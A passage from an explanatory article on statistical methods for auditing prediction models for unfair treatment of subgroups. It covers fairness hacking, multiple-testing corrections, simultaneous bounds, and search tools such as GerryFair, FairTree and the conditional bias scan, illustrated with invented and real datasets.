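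Basing the minimum group size on the smallest gap worth detecting gives a much lower limit. Detecting a five-point gap takes 280 people, which is 2.8% of this test set. With that minimum and a maximum overlap of 0.7, the procedure returns the same 16 groups as it does with a 5% minimum.

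## Does a fixed procedure prevent cherry-picking and false alarms?

A fixed procedure stops an auditor from deciding which groups to name after seeing the results, but someone can still choose the settings with a result in mind. The procedure also produces a long list of groups, which increases the chance of *false alarms*, gaps that appear in the sample by chance and do not exist in the population.

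### Fairness hacking

Researchers commit p-hacking when they try many analyses and report only the statistically significant ones. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, argue that choosing groups for an audit can work the same way, though the aim may also be to avoid a significant result. A company may want to hide a group that its model treats badly, so it looks for an analysis with no significant gap. A critic may want to find such a group, whether or not the gap is real.

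To show how easy cherry-picking can be, they invented 100 people with 1,000 yes-or-no attributes assigned at random, and a model that is right 75% of the time for everyone. Each attribute splits the people into two groups of about 50, so the standard error on the difference in error rates is nearly 9 percentage points. About 50 of the 1,000 attributes will show a gap of 17 points or more, enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. A critic could report any of these, and the company could reply with one of the many attributes that show no gap.

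They then used a US survey of medical spending. Their model predicted how much health care patients would use, and they compared its results across 134 yes-or-no attributes. These were the gaps between the two racial groups:

| Metric | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 12.1 points | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rate | 6.4 points | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
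| Selection rate | 8.4 points | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

An auditor who tests only race finds three significant gaps, but if the auditor tests all 134 attributes and corrects for multiple testing, only the gap in selection rates remains significant. (Meding and Hagendorff write that the error-rate gap is the one that remains significant, but this is inconsistent with their own intervals.) A critic can therefore make the racial gaps look more certain by not mentioning the other 133 attributes, and a company can make two of the gaps lose significance by adding attributes that nobody worries about.

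Auditors can also cherry-pick the metric. Of 12 metrics that Meding and Hagendorff calculated for race, 8 pointed to bias against Black people and 4 to bias against white people. Correcting for the number of tests does not solve this, because metrics can give different results even when a difference between groups is real. In another invented example, the model was far less accurate for one group than for the other. Several metrics showed a significant gap, but the selection rate did not.

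### What the rule removes and what it leaves open

Once the features are fixed, the crossing rule lists every combination of their values, so nobody can include men in manual jobs but leave out women in manual jobs, or add an odd combination because it looked bad. But someone still has to choose the features, the bins, the maximum depth, the minimum support, the maximum overlap, the ranking and the metric. With three reasonable options for each of these seven choices, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible audits of the same model on the same people.

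In the invented dataset of 10,000 people, one change is enough to hide the main problem:

| Change to the original settings | Largest gap on the list |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 points (women in manual jobs) |
| Leave out type of job | 1.4 points (women in the north) |
| Leave out sex | 3.4 points (manual workers in the north) |
| Allow only one feature per group | 2.3 points (manual workers) |
| Raise the minimum support from 5% to 12% | 3.4 points (manual workers in the north) |

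None of these changes would look suspicious, because job titles are often missing or messy, a list of single features is easy to read, and a minimum of 12% guarantees at least 1,200 people per group. The choice of bins gives similar freedom, as with splitting prior offences at three or at eight in the COMPAS data.

### Why the limits should ignore the results

The size and overlap limits remove groups, so an auditor could use them to cherry-pick unless the limits depend only on people's features. If they do, the list of remaining groups is the same for every model, and anyone with the feature table can reproduce it without seeing any predictions and check that no group is missing.

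Selecting groups by their gaps also exaggerates the gaps. Suppose an audit covers 100 separate groups of 100 people, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. The worst group will typically have a measured rate of about 18%. It ranks worst partly because chance inflated its rate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Selecting groups by size does not introduce this bias.

A third advantage is that the auditor knows how many tests to correct for. In the invented dataset, the limits cut 26 candidates to 16 without anyone looking at the model's errors, so a correction for 16 tests is enough. If the auditor had measured all 24 candidates that were large enough and kept the 16 with the largest gaps, the correction would have to cover all 24.

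The overlap limit may drop whichever of two similar groups has the worse results. With a high maximum overlap, that drawback seems acceptable in return for a list that nobody can change after seeing the results.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes before the analysis, registering the plan publicly, labelling anything else as exploratory and correcting the intervals. They take these remedies from the literature on p-hacking and do not test them on audits. The invented dataset allows a rough test of registration and of two other remedies, namely reporting every group and showing several settings.

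Registering the settings prevents an auditor from raising the minimum support from 10% to 12% after seeing the results. But this only prevents cherry-picking if whoever chooses the settings doesn't already know the results. A developer who has tested the model internally may know that it fails women in manual jobs, and could register a minimum of 12% to exclude them. An outsider should therefore choose the settings, or each one should follow from a stated reason, such as the smallest gap worth detecting. Registering audits when they start would also help, because otherwise a company could commission five and publish only the most favorable one.

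Reporting every group that meets the minimum size, with counts, can let a reader work out error rates for smaller groups. Even at a minimum of 12%, the list includes women in the north and women in office jobs in the north, so a reader can find the 25% error rate of women in manual jobs there by subtracting the second group's counts from the first's. This fails if the auditor left out type of job altogether, because the table then has no counts by job.

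Reporting results under several settings helps only if the settings are well chosen. An auditor who reports minimums of 12%, 15%, 20% and 25% would find the same highest error rate, 13.4%, at each one. The result would look robust, but the audit would still miss the main problem. A rule such as "also report half and double the chosen minimum" would catch it, because a minimum of 6% puts women in manual jobs back on the list.

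Registration and full reporting make most forms of cherry-picking harder, but the choice of features remains the weak point. It is the only setting for which readers can't work out what results a different choice would have given.

### How many false alarms to expect

Even an honest auditor who registers the settings in advance can find gaps that aren't real. If a model treats everyone alike and the auditor runs 16 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

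The 16 groups in the invented audit are not independent, which lowers the risk of a false alarm somewhat. Comparing women with everyone else is the same test as comparing men with everyone else, and the same is true of north and south and of manual and office workers, so there are only 13 distinct tests. The risk is therefore at most 49%. Overlap between the other groups lowers it further, but it stays far above 5%.

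Longer lists make false alarms almost certain. Ten unrelated two-valued features, each evenly split, give 1,160 candidate groups at a maximum depth of three. In a test set of 10,000 people, the smallest group has about 1,250 and no two groups overlap by more than about 0.5, so neither limit removes any of them. Even a fair model would show significant gaps at the 5% level in about 58 groups. About half of these would seem to do worse than average, so a critic could follow the procedure and still have about 29 groups to cite.

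### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 16 tests, a gap counts only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.31% of the time. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm at 5% or less.

In the invented dataset, the error rate is 11.4% for women in the north and 9.5% for everyone else. Chance would produce a difference that large about 0.7% of the time (p ≈ 0.007). That would be convincing if the auditor had tested only this group, but it is not significant after correcting for 16 groups. Women in manual jobs have an error rate of 25%, compared with 8.3% for everyone else. That difference is 16.7 standard errors, so it would remain significant even after correcting for millions of tests.

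The Bonferroni correction remains valid when groups overlap, but it is stricter than necessary. Testing sixteen copies of the same group amounts to one test, yet Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by 16. Dropping near-duplicates before testing recovers some of the lost statistical power, which is another reason to limit overlap.

Strictness matters because it also hides real problems. Suppose a group of 500 people has a true error rate 5 points above everyone else's 10%. The chance of detecting this depends heavily on how many other groups are on the list:

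| Tests in the audit | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 16 | 78% |
| 1,160 | 36% |

This is why padding an audit with irrelevant features can hide gaps. An auditor can protect the most important comparisons by giving them a separate false-alarm budget, for example 2.5% for a few protected groups named in advance and 2.5% for the generated list. In the medical survey, if race were the only attribute named in advance, its gaps in error rate and selection rate would both be significant under this split, however many other attributes the audit covered.

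### Controlling the share of false flags

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than many audits need. An auditor who flags groups for further investigation may accept a few mistakes as long as most flags are right. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control the false discovery rate. The auditor ranks the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares each p-value with a threshold of 5% × rank / number of tests. The auditor then flags the last group that meets its threshold and every group ranked before it. In the invented audit, the auditor flags eight groups with Bonferroni and ten with Benjamini–Hochberg. The two extra groups are women in the north and women in the south, whose p-values of 0.007 are well below the threshold of 0.031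 for rank ten. Five of the ten flagged groups have lower error rates than average.

When groups overlap, the procedure's guarantee against false flags may not apply. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, prove that the procedure controls false flags for their fairness test, but only when the groups have no members in common. Crossing features almost always produces groups that share members. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, holds however the tests depend on each other. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 3.4 for 16 groups and 6 for 221. In the invented audit, the stricter version flags the same ten groups as the original procedure.

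The other difficulty, which would remain even with a perfect guarantee, is that near-duplicates of real problems allow more false alarms by lowering the share of flags that are false. Suppose one real gap appears on the list in 19 near-identical versions, and the audit also flags one unrelated group by mistake. Only 1 flag in 20, or 5%, is false, but the audit has made just two distinct findings, and one of them is false. The overlap limit reduces this effect.

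A statistically significant gap can also be too small to matter, especially in a big dataset. Tang and colleagues test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance, rather than whether it exceeds zero. With a tolerance of 5 points, only women in manual jobs would have an unacceptably high error rate in the invented audit.

Their strict test is meant for formal findings and their most sensitive test for early warnings. When a group's gap is exactly at the tolerance, the strict test wrongly declares a violation 5% of the time in large samples, and the most sensitive test does so 12.6% of the time with the settings they used. Having separate tests is sensible, but it adds one more choice to register in advance, since a company would naturally prefer the strict test and a critic the sensitive one.

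### What corrected audits find in real data

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) includes audits of three standard datasets after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The groups come from crossing protected attributes, with up to four features for the Adult income data and three for the others. The metric is the share of people with a positive true outcome for whom the model predicts one, and each group's figure is compared with everyone else's. The counts are averages over ten random splits of the data:

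| Dataset | People in the test set | Groups audited | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 40,700 | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2,483 | 35 | 27 |
| German Credit | 500 | 31 | 0.3 |

If the correction works as intended, only about 3 of the 61 Adult gaps should be false alarms. Chance clearly does not explain most of the gaps in the Adult and COMPAS data.

The 61 significant gaps include repeat counts of the same problems, because the audits set no limit on overlap between groups. They excluded only groups with fewer than two members. The 35 COMPAS groups are all the candidates that two races, two sexes and three age bands can produce (3 × 3 × 4 − 1). If the model treats men and women differently, "men" and "women" both count as violations, and so may most of the narrower groups inside them.

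The German Credit result doesn't prove fairness either, because many of the groups are tiny. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that a real gap in a small group can go undetected, which would benefit a company trying to hide one.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes combining a gap's size and certainty in one figure, the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. Compared with everyone else, women in manual jobs would have a significant excess of about 14 points, and women in the north about half a point. This ranks groups better than p-values alone. However, any gap whose interval includes zero scores zero, so a severe but uncertain problem scores the same as no problem.

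### Testing on fresh data

Another way to deal with chance is to find the groups in one part of the data and test them in another. A gap that arose by chance in the first part is unlikely to reappear in the second.

In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) built a search tool around this idea. They split each dataset into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for groups, testing the groups and evaluating the results. The tool searches for groups in which the model is unusually bad at ranking positive cases above negative ones. To test a group, it draws 1,000 random sets of people that match the group's size and mix of outcomes, and counts how often the model does at least as badly on them. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

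Siegl and colleagues compared a search that ranks groups only by their gaps with one that also favours larger groups and a balanced mix of outcomes. Both had a minimum size of 20:

| Dataset | Records | Average size of the top five by gap alone | How many of the five passed on fresh data | Passed when the search also favoured size and balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 1 | 99 of 100 |
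| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0 | 0 of 41 |

Only one of the 25 groups with the largest gaps passed the test on fresh data. These groups were barely above the minimum size, as expected if chance produced their large gaps. Some of the gaps that failed may still be real, because a group with 25 members is usually too small to confirm a gap. But without this test, a report listing the worst groups would consist almost entirely of findings that could not be confirmed.

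Overlapping groups remain dependent even after the data is split. If five versions of one group reach the test, they share most of their members there too, so they tend to pass or fail together. Siegl and colleagues therefore use a correction that allows for any kind of dependence.

An auditor whose list of groups depends only on features doesn't need to hold data back, because the results played no part in choosing the groups. Holding back half would also make differences harder to detect. In the invented dataset, the result for women in the north would fall from 2.7 standard errors to about 1.9, and would no longer be significant even without a correction. Fresh data is most useful when an auditor has explored the results before choosing the groups, or has changed a setting after seeing them.

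### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate margins of error that are wide enough to be right for all the groups simultaneously. Their method uses bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test set, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each group, calculate how far its gap has moved, relative to the movement one would expect for a group of that size.
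3. Record the largest of these movements across all the groups.
4. Repeat many times, and find the value that the largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
5. Use that value to set the margin for every group.

Because the value comes from the worst movement anywhere on the list, all the bounds hold together with a probability of about 95% in large samples. The procedure also accounts for overlap automatically. Each redrawn sample affects all the groups at once, so near-duplicates move together, and two identical groups give the same margin as one. A Bonferroni correction would count the duplicate as another test and widen the margin.

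The gaps for small groups vary so much that they would dominate step 3, so Cherian and Candès set a size threshold, 1% of the data in their example. Above it, the margin grows by the usual factor of about 1.4 each time a group's size halves, but below it the margin quadruples with each halving. The threshold acts as a soft minimum size, because every group stays on the list but the bounds for the smallest are too wide to support any conclusion.

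The method can handle very large numbers of overlapping groups. In one test, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 records to set bounds for 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input variable. The model predicted intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The bounds showed, with 95% confidence, that the intervals contained it at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length one.

Simultaneous bounds are particularly useful against a company that wants to hide a problem. If the upper bound on every group's gap is below the tolerance, the company has evidence that its model is acceptable for every group. If it has too little data, the bounds will be too wide to support that claim. By contrast, when an audit only looks for significant gaps, a small test set helps the company.

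Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging groups because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance. They audited COMPAS scores for 6,781 people across 58 combinations of race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the overall rate, and aimed to keep false flags to 10% of all flags.

### Correcting for a whole search in clinical trials

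Medical researchers have the same problem when they search a trial for patients whom a treatment harms. Forest search, the main method in León and Anderson's *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), starts with a fixed list of candidate subgroups much like the one that crossing produces. It cuts each numeric characteristic at its mean, median and quartiles and combines up to two conditions. Two characteristics give at most 136 candidates. The list depends only on patients' characteristics, not on their treatment or outcomes. The search then reports the candidate in which the treatment looks most harmful.

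León and Anderson simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect in about an eighth of patients and clearly benefited the rest, so it harmed no group. With deliberately permissive thresholds, forest search still flagged a harmed subgroup in 66% of the simulated trials, and two other methods did so in 70% and 98%. They measured harm with the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients with and without the treatment suffer a bad outcome, with values above 1 meaning harm. In the chosen subgroups, the uncorrected ratio was too high by 57% to 63% on average.

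To correct this, León and Anderson repeat the whole search on reweighted data. Each run gives every patient a random weight, recalculates the effect in every candidate subgroup with those weights, and picks a winner again. The winner's estimate is usually higher than it was in the original data, and the average rise shows how much the original search exaggerated the effect. Subtracting that rise brought the average error to between −10% and +7%. As in Cherian and Candès's method, using the same weights for every subgroup accounts for overlap, because the estimates for two nearly identical subgroups rise and fall together.

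The correction depends on the list staying the same from run to run. If the outcomes determine which candidates are listed, new data would have produced a different list, and the correction doesn't account for that part of the search. León and Anderson (2026) found some evidence that this matters in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*. They tested bounds that should hold in 95% of trials. Among trials that reported a subgroup, the bounds on the chosen subgroup held in 93% to 97% with forest search and in 83% to 96% with a method that uses outcomes to propose its candidates.

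They also searched a real breast cancer trial with 686 patients. Overall, hormone therapy reduced the hazard to about 0.7 times its level without treatment. The search picked out 75 patients with no measured oestrogen receptors and few progesterone receptors, in whom the therapy appeared to more than double the hazard (hazard ratio 2.22). The correction lowered the ratio to 1.28, with a lower bound of 0.63, so the therapy might reduce the hazard in this group too.

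A fixed list also lets researchers calculate how often a search would raise at least one false alarm. For the same 686 patients, León and Anderson simulated outcomes in which the treatment helped everyone, with a hazard ratio of 0.75. The usual screening rule, which requires a subgroup to be 1.64 standard errors above the point of no effect, still flagged a harmed subgroup 43% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10%, they calculated a cutoff of 2.73 from the overlaps between the candidates. The 75 patients reached only 2.44, so the search would have reported nothing under the stricter rule.

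An auditor with a fixed list of subgroups can use the same approach by reweighting the people in the test set, recalculating every gap and seeing how far the largest one moves. This matters most when someone quotes only the worst group from a long report. If several groups have gaps close to the largest, the largest is probably an overestimate. In the invented audit the correction would be almost zero, because the gap for women in manual jobs is more than six standard errors larger than any other group's and would be the largest in practically every run.

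## Is it better to list groups in advance or to search for the worst one?

The crossing rule lists groups before anyone looks at the model's errors. The alternative is to use the errors to search for the group that the model treats worst. A search can find groups that no readable list would include, such as combinations of six features or age ranges with unusual endpoints. But the groups it reports depend on the model and the sample, and the search may be slow or incomplete.

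### Auditing as a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues designed the best-known search. Their auditing program uses each person's protected attributes, the true outcome and the model's decision, but not the model's other inputs. It searches for the group with the largest weighted gap, which is the gap times the group's share of the population. For false positive rates, the share counts only members whose true outcome is negative.

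They proved that this search is equivalent to guessing the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. Suppose a model accepts half of all people, and someone guesses that it rejects everyone in a certain group and accepts everyone else. If the group's acceptance rate is below average, then:

share of correct guesses = ½ + 2 × weighted gap

In the example where the model accepts only black men and white women, the weighted gap for black women is 25% × 50 points, or 12.5 points. Guessing that the model rejects black women and accepts everyone else is right 75% of the time, since it is wrong only for white men. The group that gives the best guesses also has the largest weighted gap, so a method that learns accurate prediction rules can find unfairly treated groups.

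Learning theorists call this problem weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the decisions perfectly, and "weak" because the learner only has to beat guessing by some margin whenever a good enough rule exists.

### Hard to compute, easier to sample

The equivalence works in both directions, so auditing is as hard as learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit efficiently on every dataset, even if the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. "Efficiently" here means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attributes.

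This result assumes that a group can combine any number of attributes. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give about 387 million combinations (3¹⁸ − 1), but only 7,176 of them use three attributes or fewer. A depth limit therefore makes exhaustive counting easy.

Unfairness to a group can be hard to detect even when the data are well behaved. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) studied groups whose members all have a weighted sum of attributes above some threshold. If a standard problem in cryptography is hard to solve, as they assumed, then no efficient algorithm can guarantee to detect unfairness to such groups, even if the attributes follow a normal distribution and the algorithm does not have to name the group. They did find an efficient approximate method for thresholds set exactly at the average, but each of those groups contains half the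 population, so the method cannot search for small minorities.

The amount of data needed is a milder problem. Kearns and colleagues point out that about *d*/ε² records are enough to estimate averages for 2*ᵈ* groups to within ε, where *d* is the number of attributes. Each extra attribute doubles the number of groups but adds only a fixed number of records. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate, for each of the 387 million combinations above, the share of the population that both belongs to the group and gets accepted. By a standard bound, about 117,000 records are enough to estimate every share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With 36 attributes, there are 1.5 × 10¹⁷ combinations, but the number of records needed rises only to 216,000.

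This is consistent with the proof by Cornelis and colleagues that eight billion people can be too few for 17 attributes, because Kearns and colleagues estimate weighted gaps. If a group makes up 1% of the population, an error of one point in its weighted gap is an error of 100 points in the gap itself. Data that are sufficient to check every group's weighted gap may therefore give almost no information about the actual gaps for small groups.

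### The Communities and Crime experiment

Since no efficient method is guaranteed to find the worst group, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as a shortcut. Their data covered 1,994 US communities, and the model used 122 features to predict which ones had violent crime rates in roughly the top 30%. They treated 18 features as protected, mainly the racial make-up of each community and its police force, and the average incomes of racial groups. A group was any set of communities for which a weighted sum of these features exceeded a threshold. The auditing program searched for the worst group by fitting a regression that predicted the model's decisions in low-crime communities from the 18 protected features.

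This search ran in every round of training. If the weighted gap of the worst group the search found exceeded a set limit, the learning algorithm adjusted the model. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The most accurate model had an error rate of about 12% and a weighted gap of 2.5 points. That could mean a 25-point gap in a group whose low-crime members make up a tenth of all communities, or a 5-point gap if they make up half. Removing the weighted gap raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for a model that always predicts low crime.

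All these figures come from the communities the model was trained on. A weighted gap of zero also means only that the regression found no unfairly treated group, and a stronger search might find one.

### Exact search by integer optimisation

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) proposed a search that can prove it has found the worst group. The search compares two sets of people, such as those the model accepts and those it rejects. The *maximum subgroup discrepancy* is the largest difference between a group's share of one set and its share of the other, across all combinations of protected attribute values.

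The same measure works for errors. In the invented test set of 10,000 people, women in manual jobs make up 25% of the errors and 8.3% of the correct predictions, a discrepancy of 16.7 points. No group has a larger discrepancy, but women in office jobs have an equal one, with 25% of the errors and 41.7% of the correct predictions. Because the measure ignores direction, the search could return women in office jobs, who have the lower error rate. An auditor who wants the worst-treated group has to search only among groups that make up a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions.

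Integer optimisation finds the worst group without listing them all. Each attribute value has a variable that is 1 if the group's definition includes it and 0 otherwise, and constraints link each person's membership to these variables. The solver can then rule out many definitions at once by showing that none of them could be worse than the worst group found so far. Another constraint sets the minimum group size, which Němeček and colleagues set at ten people.

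The method was tested on ten sets of US census data with 3 to 14 protected attributes and up to five billion possible groups. The solver nearly always proved within ten minutes that it had found the maximum. The 13 runs that timed out all came from three datasets with many attributes and records. The estimates also settled at smaller sample sizes than those of most other distance measures.

These experiments tested speed and stability, but not statistical power or false alarms. The discrepancy is not adjusted for chance, so an auditor needs a separate test of how large it could be by chance if the model were fair.

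In a follow-up, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, proved that their measure and the weighted gap in acceptance rates always pick the same worst group. For any group:

discrepancy = weighted gap / (share accepted × share rejected)

The denominator is the same for every group, so it cannot change their order. On census samples of 50,000 people, the solver consistently found groups with notably larger gaps than GerryFair, the software of Kearns and colleagues, did, even when the solver ran for only five minutes. Both looked for groups based on weighted sums of attributes. An audit with GerryFair could therefore pass a model whose gap exceeds the limit.

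An integer solver's failure to find an unfairly treated group does not prove fairness either. Hsu and colleagues warn that rounding errors and the shortcuts that make solvers fast can lead to wrong answers.

### Conditional bias scan

The searches above compare a group with the whole population or with another broad set of people. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, instead compare members of a protected class with similar people outside it, such as Black men with other men. Their conditional bias scan has four steps:

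1. Choose a protected class and a metric, such as Black defendants and the false positive rate.
2. Estimate what result each member would get if the model treated them like non-members with the same other features.
3. Search for the subgroup of the class whose actual results depart most significantly from these estimates.
4. Shuffle the labels that show who belongs to the class, repeat the whole search many times, and count how often the shuffled data give an equally strong result.

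The scan can find subgroups that include several values of one feature, such as "under 25 or over 45", which crossing cannot produce. A feature with 10 values allows 1,023 selections of values, but a property of the score that Boxer and colleagues use lets the scan find the highest-scoring one by checking at most 19. The scan improves the selection for one feature at a time until the score stops rising, then starts again from a random point. It can still miss the best overall combination, though repeated starts make this less likely.

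The shuffling in step 4 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for the whole search, however many groups it covers. An auditor who scans for bias against several protected classes needs a separate test for each class.

Boxer and colleagues tested the scan on 100 datasets with real COMPAS defendants' features and invented outcomes. They planted a bias against a random subgroup in each dataset, then calculated the Jaccard index between that subgroup and the one each method found. All four versions of the scan located the bias more accurately than GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, a tool that finds and corrects inaccurate predictions. The other tools came close only when the bias affected the whole protected class. This comparison shows how well each method locates a bias, not how often it detects one. It also favours the scan somewhat, because the other two tools were designed mainly to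 improve models.

The simulations also showed how the scan's results can be misread. In some datasets, the planted subgroup had more positive outcomes than similar people outside the class, and the predictions correctly reflected this. The versions of the scan that compare error rates still flagged the subgroup. Its error rates did differ, so this was not a statistical false alarm, but adjusting the predictions in response would have made them less accurate.

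In the real COMPAS data, the scan for racial bias picked out Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, 44% of Black defendants and 19% of others had a score of 5 or more, which Boxer and colleagues count as high risk. The figures for both sexes together were 42% and 20%, so the search added little to a comparison by race alone. The scan for age bias was more informative. Overall, risk scores were about equally accurate for defendants under 25 and older ones, but among men with at most five prior offences, the older ones reoffended less often than younger ones with similar scores.

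### FairTree and SliceLine

The conditional bias scan and maximum subgroup discrepancy both require the auditor to cut numeric features into bins. Debelak's tool, FairTree, does not. To test age, it sorts people by age and adds up the model's errors one person at a time, after subtracting the average error from each. If the model treats all ages alike, the running total stays near zero. If the model overpredicts for young people, the total climbs to a peak and then falls back, and the peak shows where to split the data. The test statistic is:

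largest distance of the running total from zero / (standard deviation of the errors × √*n*)

Suppose there are 400 people, the standard deviation is 0.5, and errors are 0.2 higher on average in the younger half. Once we subtract the overall average, each younger person adds about 0.1, so the total peaks near 20. The statistic is then 20 / (0.5 × 20) = 2, which is above the 5% significance threshold of 1.36 for a single feature.

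FairTree corrects for the number of features, splits the data on the feature with the strongest result, and repeats the test in each part. A second test, on squared errors, detects people whose predictions are more scattered. Debelak suggests that scatter often requires more data about those people, while a consistent error in one direction may require changing how the model learns.

Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine, a 2021 tool that combines categorical features and returns the groups with the highest average loss. The simulated task was grading essays. Each dataset had five yes-or-no features, and in datasets with a bias, one of them shifted the grades. Debelak also tried a version of FairTree that shuffles group labels instead of using a running total. These are the shares of 1,000 simulated datasets in which each method flagged something:

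| People | Planted bias | FairTree, running total | FairTree, shuffling | SliceLine, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| 500 | None | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| 1,000 | None | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 11% | 6% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 94% | 9% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 17% | 14% |

The first three rows of the table show false alarms and the last three show power. SliceLine's results depend heavily on a setting that controls how large an effect a group must show to be flagged. At the default setting, SliceLine flagged nothing in any condition, including those with larger biases. At the tuned setting used in the table, it raised false alarms in nearly all the smallest datasets.

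Part of FairTree's advantage comes from the data each method receives. FairTree's running total keeps the direction of each error. SliceLine receives squared errors, which have no direction, and a shift of 0.2 raises their average only from about 0.25 to 0.29. An ordinary error rate has no direction either, so FairTree's advantage may be smaller in an audit that uses one.

FairTree is also less likely to detect bias when it affects a small group. In samples of 500 people, the running-total test found a bias of 0.25 in 91% of datasets when the bias affected 100 people, but in only 32% when it affected 50.

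Debelak also planted faults in a model's predictions on US income data, including an error of 0.35 for everyone under 25. With ages in ten-year bins, FairTree placed the break at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine missed the planted faults and returned men as the worst group. Binning can therefore keep either tool from finding a sharp cutoff, and a crossing rule with the same bins would have the same weakness.

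But FairTree splits on one feature at a time, so it can miss a problem that no single feature reveals. In a simulation that penalised only boys who wrote on one topic, the running-total test found the problem almost every time, because boys as a whole also had lower grades. With the model that accepts only black men and white women, FairTree would find nothing to split on.

### Learning the groups first, then freezing them

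Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, use an approach between listing and searching. They learn groups, which they call pockets, on one part of the data and fix them before reading any outcomes in the part they use for the audit. They form one set of pockets by training a random forest (a set of decision trees) to predict the outcome, and they treat two people as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch. A second set groups people by the features that matter most in a linear model. The combined audit uses both sets.

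The audit forms the pockets without using race, sex or the audited model's errors. It then measures the average prediction error in each pocket and how much that error differs between demographic groups within it. Pockets with too little data stay in the report, marked "untested".

Modenesi and colleagues simulated 17 scenarios in which an error affected only one demographic group. In 15 of them, the combined audit located the affected people better than the strongest alternative grouping. In 15 other scenarios, the error affected everyone in one region of the data. The combined audit beat every alternative in 12 of these, but in only 8 when the error was twice as large.

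The method did worst when the fault was tied to a feature unrelated to the outcome, because the forest rarely uses such features. In one of these scenarios, groups learned from the model's errors scored 0.75 and the combined audit scored 0.43, on a scale where 1 means flagging exactly the right people.

When no error was planted, the combined audit raised a false alarm in about 5% of simulations or fewer in most designs. The main exception was a test for errors in whole pockets, which had a false alarm rate of 9% when the records came from 150 correlated clusters, such as hospitals. Modenesi and colleagues conclude that such data need a stricter threshold.

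They also used synthetic data based on real records to audit a commercial score with which US health systems chose patients for extra care. After they converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, it looked accurate overall, averaging 1.35 against an observed 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in the four healthier groups.

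The audit uses only 30% of the records, which makes margins of error about 1.8 times as wide as they would be with all of them. The pockets also depend on the recorded outcome, so if the records understate illness in some patients, the grouping may be distorted.

### Choosing between a list and a search

A search covers more groups than a list, but each finding needs stronger evidence. In the earlier example of a 5-point gap in a group of 500 people, a Bonferroni correction for 16 groups left a 78% chance of detection. Correcting for all 387 million combinations of 18 attributes would cut that to roughly 1%. Shuffling loses less power, but a wide search still needs a higher threshold than a short list. A list is therefore better at confirming problems in the groups it contains, but only a search can find a problem that depends on a fourth feature or an unexpected age cutoff.

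Whether the results are easy to understand depends on the type of group, not on whether the auditor searched for it. Maximum subgroup discrepancy returns the same kind of combination as crossing does, such as "women in manual jobs". A group defined by a weighted sum of 18 features would mean little to a court or a developer. Pockets are somewhere between the two, because a label such as "high blood pressure and many earlier conditions" describes typical members without defining exactly who belongs.

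Fixed groups are clearly better for comparing models. Suppose a search finds that one model's worst group is women in manual jobs, with a gap of 15 points, and a second model's is men in the south, with a gap of 6. If both searches were exhaustive and looked for the largest plain gap, the second model has the smaller maximum, but its result does not give its gap for women in manual jobs. A list gives that gap for both models, and so do frozen pockets. Modenesi and colleagues used one set of pockets to audit three models.

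Searching makes it harder for a company to hide a badly treated group by leaving it off a list, but the company could still use a weak search and truthfully report that it found nothing. SliceLine, for example, found nothing at its default setting even when a bias was present. Debelak warns that choosing a convenient loss function can also hide problems. A search that found nothing is harder to check than a fixed list, because checking it means running a better search.

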